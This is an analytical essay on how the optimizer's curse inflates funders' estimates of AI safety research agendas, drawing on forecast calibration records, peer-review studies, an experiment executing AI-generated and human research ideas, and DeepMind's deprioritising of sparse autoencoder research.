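Nobody can observe an agenda's promise, so the forecast must be about something people can check, such as whether an AI developer will report using the technique in a released model by the end of 2028. The funder should record the probability, the deadline and who will judge the result. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten or more years and learned little, partly because many were too vague to score. The outcome should also be related to the agenda's promise, because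 a team can publish three papers on schedule without making AI any safer.

If the forecast is a number, such as the rating that reviewers will give the finished work, disappointment is the average of forecast minus result across the funded projects. Luck affects each result, so a reliable average requires many projects. For example, if the expected disappointment is 0.5 points and the individual gaps have a standard deviation of 2 points, the funder needs 64 projects to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.25 points, half the expected disappointment.

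If the results are on the same scale as the estimates, the funder can also plot the results against the estimates. Agendas with an unbiased estimate V have an average true value of m + B(V − m), so the slope of the line through the points is the shrinkage factor B. If the funder had kept half of each estimate's distance from the mean and then found a slope of 0.2, it would know that it had shrunk the estimates too little. The funder could not have got this evidence about its prior from the original ratings.

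Rejected projects need forecasts too, because only comparing them with chosen projects can separate the curse from advocates' optimism. Some rejected applicants find money elsewhere, and a funder can follow their progress, but those are the applicants another funder liked. Funding a random selection of harmless rejected proposals would give a cleaner comparison. A funder that chose two a year would have ten cases after five years, enough to reveal only a large difference.

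### Fresh estimates by new judges

A funder that can't wait years for results can ask new judges to rate the winner now. As in cross-fitting, if the new judges' errors are unrelated to the first panel's, they do not favour the winner. On average, the drop from the first estimate to the second then equals the expected disappointment, and the funder can measure this drop without observing the project's true promise.

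The argument fails when both panels make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of ten agendas, the winner's estimate averaged 2.18 above the mean and its true value averaged 1.09. If errors shared by both panels made up half of the noise variance, the second panel would put the winner at 1.63 on average. The funder would see the estimate drop by 0.54, but it would still be 0.54 too high.

The new judges should rate the chosen agenda alongside some rejected ones without knowing which was chosen, because otherwise they may defer to the earlier decision. The funder also has to avoid using the new estimates to choose again. If it commissions new estimates for its top five agendas and funds whichever scores highest, that agenda's new estimate is also likely to be too high.

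### Research ideas rated before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) came closest to an experiment on this question in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea for a language model research project within that person's preferred topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a four-page paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the results. Other reviewers had already rated the same ideas as written proposals.

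| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas had looked clearly better than the human ideas on paper, but their scores fell significantly more on all four measures. They ended up below the human ideas, although with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

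Regression to the mean is the tendency of things picked for extreme scores to score closer to average when measured again. It seems an obvious explanation here, because only the AI ideas had been heavily selected. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) reports that the system wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, and that removing near-duplicates left about 5% of them. Claude then ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and in a separate version one of the researchers picked the best by hand. The human experts wrote one idea each, and nobody selected among those.

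But the reviewers whose scores appear in the "before" columns had no part in that selection, and the later study did not choose ideas by their scores. Selection could therefore have inflated their ratings only through errors they shared with Claude, not through errors peculiar to Claude's ranking. Some shared error is likely, because the researchers chose Claude as the ranker for being best at telling which paper in a pair conference reviewers had accepted (it was right for 71% of pairs), so it probably also favoured whatever reviewers wrongly like. Selection may thus explain part of the drop. Alternatively, AI-written ideas in general may have looked better on paper than they were. Carrying out AI ideas drawn at random from the unranked pool would separate the two explanations.

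Si and colleagues looked for other causes of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it had. The paper reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and weak experiments that the proposal reviewers had overlooked. In six of the AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned evaluation by human judges with a cheaper automatic one, but leaving those six out hardly changed the result. Poor work on the AI ideas is an unlikely cause, since reviewers rated the AI and human projects almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The human ideas also lost 0.63 points overall, perhaps because people judge a finished paper more harshly than a plan. If that harshness affected both groups equally, 1.35 points of the AI ideas' fall remain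 unexplained.

More worrying for a funder, the first ratings barely predicted how individual ideas would score later. Within each group, the ideas regressed almost completely to the mean, with a correlation between overall scores before and after of −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. Because the samples were small, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and nearly 0.6, respectively. If the true correlation for the human ideas is 0.16, the top-rated of ten, with a first rating 1.54 standard deviations above average, would on average finish only 0.25 standard deviations above.

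All the projects tested ways of prompting language models, and each took about three months. Only six concerned safety. An agenda that runs for years may be easier to judge because it has a track record, or harder because so much can change.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used a more objective outcome, namely which of two published methods had won on more benchmarks. Five experts predicted the winner in each of 45 difficult pairs, and their majority was right 48.9% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, somewhat more than the 69% expected from five people tossing coins.

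The same study contains a small optimizer's curse. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but the researchers picked those experts by their scores on the same questions. With about nine questions per topic, the best of five independent guessers would score about 69%. Wen and colleagues present the 60% as a ceiling on human performance, which is fair as long as it isn't read as an estimate of how those experts would do on new questions.

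Records of past results may help more than another panel. A version of GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs got 77% of the full test set right, and 64.4% of the pairs the experts had struggled with. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) achieved 77.1% on its own set of pairs with a much smaller model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), giving models the results of earlier experiments often improved their rankings of new ones more than switching to a different model did. These systems predict benchmark scores, which may have little to do with how promising an agenda is, but their results suggest that a funder's archive of forecasts and outcomes could help it choose projects as well as check its staff.

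### Do reviewers' scores predict results?

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Earlier research on more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 had found that a score ten points worse went with about 15% fewer citations, after adjusting for the applicant's past work. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed the 102,740 of those grants with scores of 20 or better, the range in which the NIH now makes most of its choices. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant from the more-cited half had a better score than one from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

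The two findings are compatible. In Fang and colleagues' figures, grants scored at 5 received about 96 more citations on average than grants scored at 15, but grants with the same score typically differed from their average by about 600 citations. The scores are therefore useful to an agency that makes thousands of grants, but a funder choosing between two finalists would gain little from them.

Studying only funded grants makes peer review scores look less informative than they are. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates this with a test for trainee pilots. Across all applicants, test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing pilot training. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, because their scores differed little while everything else that affects success varied as before. Scores of funded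 NIH applications are also clustered near the top, with 97% of those from 2007 and 2008 scoring 30 or better.

A narrow range of estimates reduces their correlation with results but does not change the slope of a straight-line relationship. A funder that checks only its funded projects should therefore look at the slope of results against estimates. The slope is still misleading if the funder used other information to choose. The NIH funded about 15% of its grants out of order, picking applications with poor scores that its staff thought were exceptions, and often had applicants fix the weaknesses first. Those projects were probably better than their scores implied, so they make the scores look less useful.

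A funder asking whether review is worth doing needs to know how well scores predict results across every application, which data on funded applications alone can't show. A funder that has already discarded the weak applications needs to know how well scores rank the rest, so the narrow range of scores that Fang and colleagues studied is the relevant one. Citations are a poor measure of value in either case. Lindner and Nakamura point out that scientists often cite papers because they support an argument, and that even heavily cited findings can fail to replicate.

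Evidence about rejected work is scarcer. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) found that funded applicants at two agencies outperformed rejected ones on average, but that the most eminent rejected applicants had more citation impact than the funded ones. The second finding compares the best rejected applicants with the average funded applicant, so the rejected applicants would probably score higher even if the agencies had chosen well.

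Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, followed 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. If the conference had accepted 10% more papers, choosing them by average review score would have yielded papers 6.6 percentile points higher in later citations than choosing them by lottery. Choosing papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, after allowing for the average score, did no better than a lottery. Some funders will fund a proposal if a single reviewer strongly supports it, on the theory that this reviewer has seen something the others missed. Wang's result fits the view that an isolated high score is mostly error. But the result concerns average citations, and a rule meant to find rare breakthroughs could succeed without raising the average. Wang also found citation records for only about 70% of the papers.

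Wang recounts how extra money from the 2009 US economic stimulus let an NIH institute fund 165 grants that would have missed its cutoff, alongside 458 that met it. The two groups had about the same citation impact per dollar, though the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. A later review of 105 studies, which Wang also cites, concluded that grant review predicts performance weakly at best.

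### Funders' own records

Coefficient Giving has published the most detailed record of any large funder of AI safety. Its staff could attach forecasts to each grant they recommended, such as a 70% chance that the grantee would reach a milestone within a year. By March 2022 they had made 2,850 forecasts across all the organisation's causes, and had scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, gives the results, including these:

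| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The staff expected between 331 and 405 of the 743 events to happen, depending on where their forecasts fell within each band. The actual number was 382. They were overconfident when nearly certain, but that finding is based on eight forecasts.

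Their forecasts were much worse at separating what would happen from what wouldn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. The staff scored 0.217, and someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecasts accounted for only about 15% of the variation in outcomes. Prieto notes that staff usually spent seconds or minutes on each one.

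These figures can't show whether the optimizer's curse affected the grants. The database covers only approved grants, and the forecasts include events the staff feared as well as events they hoped for, so the forecasts could be well calibrated overall even if staff were too optimistic about the outcomes they wanted. The person who made a forecast usually also scored it, and 487 forecasts were overdue. Most importantly, meeting a milestone such as hiring two researchers on time doesn't establish that a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe.

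GiveWell did a similar exercise with 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 it made between 2021 and 2023. In GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024), events that staff thought likely happened a little less often than predicted, and unlikely events a little more often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of them came true. Noisy estimates produce this pattern before shrinkage, whereas optimism about every event would have made all the forecasts too high. GiveWell could therefore improve its forecasts by moving them all slightly towards the middle. It did find that both it and its grantees were too optimistic about timing, and it plans to compare past grants with what it had expected of them.

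Manifund, a platform that gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute, has reviewed some of its AI safety grants. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) discusses three favourites and three that seemed poor fits for the programme. One favourite was $143,200 for developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. The grant was meant to establish whether the agenda was worth pursuing. Richardson thinks the agenda was, but admits to only a shallow understanding of it. Another favourite, a 2024 survey of AI safety research, got about half as much approval from forum readers as the previous year's edition. Richardson had hoped for somewhat more but would still have backed the grant.

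The review is candid, but it barely measures how far projects fell short of expectations. Richardson calls its judgements "low-confidence" and does not compare forecasts with results. Manifund picked the favourites after seeing how they had gone, and was asking readers to fund the next round. Richardson's main complaints about the three poor fits were that the recipients were already well funded, that one grantmaker had backed their own organisation's project, or that too little information was public, rather than that the projects had failed.

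### Eighteen forecasts that come due in 2028

In August 2026, FutureSearch published forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money. The company sells the AI forecasting tool that produced them, so it has an interest in their looking useful, but it has also committed itself to numbers that anyone can check. The general question was whether, by 31 December 2028, a named outsider would take some costly and publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. Each proposal got its own version of the question and three probabilities, for a donor who gave nothing, part of the requested sum or all of it. Here are six of them:

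| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Sum requested | Chance if the donor gives nothing | Chance if the donor gives it all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians from non-US G7 countries back its campaign statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% |
| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% |
| World-models agenda | A recognised safety group adopts newly published work | $200,000 | 21% | 34% |
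| Tiling-agents research | Two safety groups adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% |
| Transluce | Two leading AI labs or safety institutes document using its tools in official evaluations | $1.96 million | 21% | 31% |
| Timaeus | Two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $589,000 | 46% | 49% |

One round of 18 forecasts can expose terrible forecasting, but it is too small to show that the forecasts are good. The probabilities that assume the donor gives nothing add up to 5.9 expected successes, and if the outcomes are independent, anything from three to nine would be unremarkable. The Brier score is only a slightly sharper test. Even if every probability is exactly right, answering 33% to all 18 questions would still earn a better score about one time in six.

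FutureSearch's main selling point is the difference between the columns, which is meant to show a donation's effect. Nobody can score that difference for a single proposal, because the donor will either give the money or not. A funder could test the differences by choosing at random which proposals to support. The differences average 14 percentage points, so the funder would need about 80 proposals in each group for a difference of that size to be twice its standard error.

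FutureSearch warns that the outcomes differ in importance, so the table is not a ranking. A donor who picked the proposal with the largest forecast gain should expect the forecast to be too high. The forecasts are also about whether other people will take up the work. An agenda could be popular with other safety groups and still not reduce the risk of catastrophe, particularly if those groups share its mistakes.

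### The case of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a short list of active "features" drawn from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each feature would match one concept the model was using, which would let people read the model's reasoning. The method became one of the most popular in interpretability. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team was giving basic research on it lower priority.

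The researchers had decided that if the method was ever going to achieve something ambitious, it should already do something useful that simpler tools could not. They tested it on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with tricks absent from the detector's training data. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

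The team said that this result alone would not have changed its plans, but other groups had found similar failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reported that simple methods matched several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. The features also had known defects, and the team thought that a real breakthrough should have been easier to find uses for. It suspected that the field had invested too much in the method. It still recommended the method for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said that it might return to it if somebody fixed the main problems.

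The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment really tested whether detectors work better on new cases when they rely on only a few concepts, so even a perfect autoencoder might have lost to the probe. Marks also thought that researchers had been choosing tasks on which interpretability had little chance of helping, and that some of the failures were evidence against interpretability as a whole. A member of the team replied that the decision had rested on many results, and that the size of the gap was still a bad sign. Another commenter argued that the probe had an unfair advantage, since an autoencoder's features contain less information than the activity they summarise.

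Later results have not settled the matter. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly rebutted an earlier negative result. On a benchmark for steering a model's behaviour, autoencoders came close to a standard fine-tuning method once the researchers used labelled examples to choose the features. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile the evidence by arguing that autoencoders may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. If so, the agenda is useful for a narrower purpose than many of its supporters had hoped.

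When the agenda that looked best falls short of expectations, that single result is almost no evidence that the optimizer's curse was the cause. An agenda that nobody selected falls short half the time, even if its estimate was unbiased. If the field picks the agenda with the highest estimate from three equally good ones, it falls short seven times in eight. One shortfall therefore raises the odds that selection was at work by a factor of only 1.75. Optimism explains the shortfall about as well, because an agenda that advocates overrate by one standard deviation of the noise falls short 84% of the time without any selection.

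*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* gives direct evidence of such a bias here. It reports that Kantamneni's team repeatedly got promising results for autoencoders that disappeared once the team tried hard to find a strong method to compare them with. Weak comparisons would have inflated estimates of the agenda before anyone ranked it against others. Nobody recorded at the outset what the agenda was expected to achieve, or knows what its rivals would have done with the same people and money.

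Detecting the curse would require estimates for many agendas, made at the same time, and a later check on all of them. The 2025 survey of research priorities could provide the estimates. Its tractability ratings cover a two-year period that ends in early 2027. A new panel that had not seen the ratings could then judge how much progress each sub-area had made for the money it received. If selection was the problem, the sub-areas with the highest ratings should have done worse than predicted and those with the lowest ratings better. If the respondents were merely optimistic, both groups should have fallen short.
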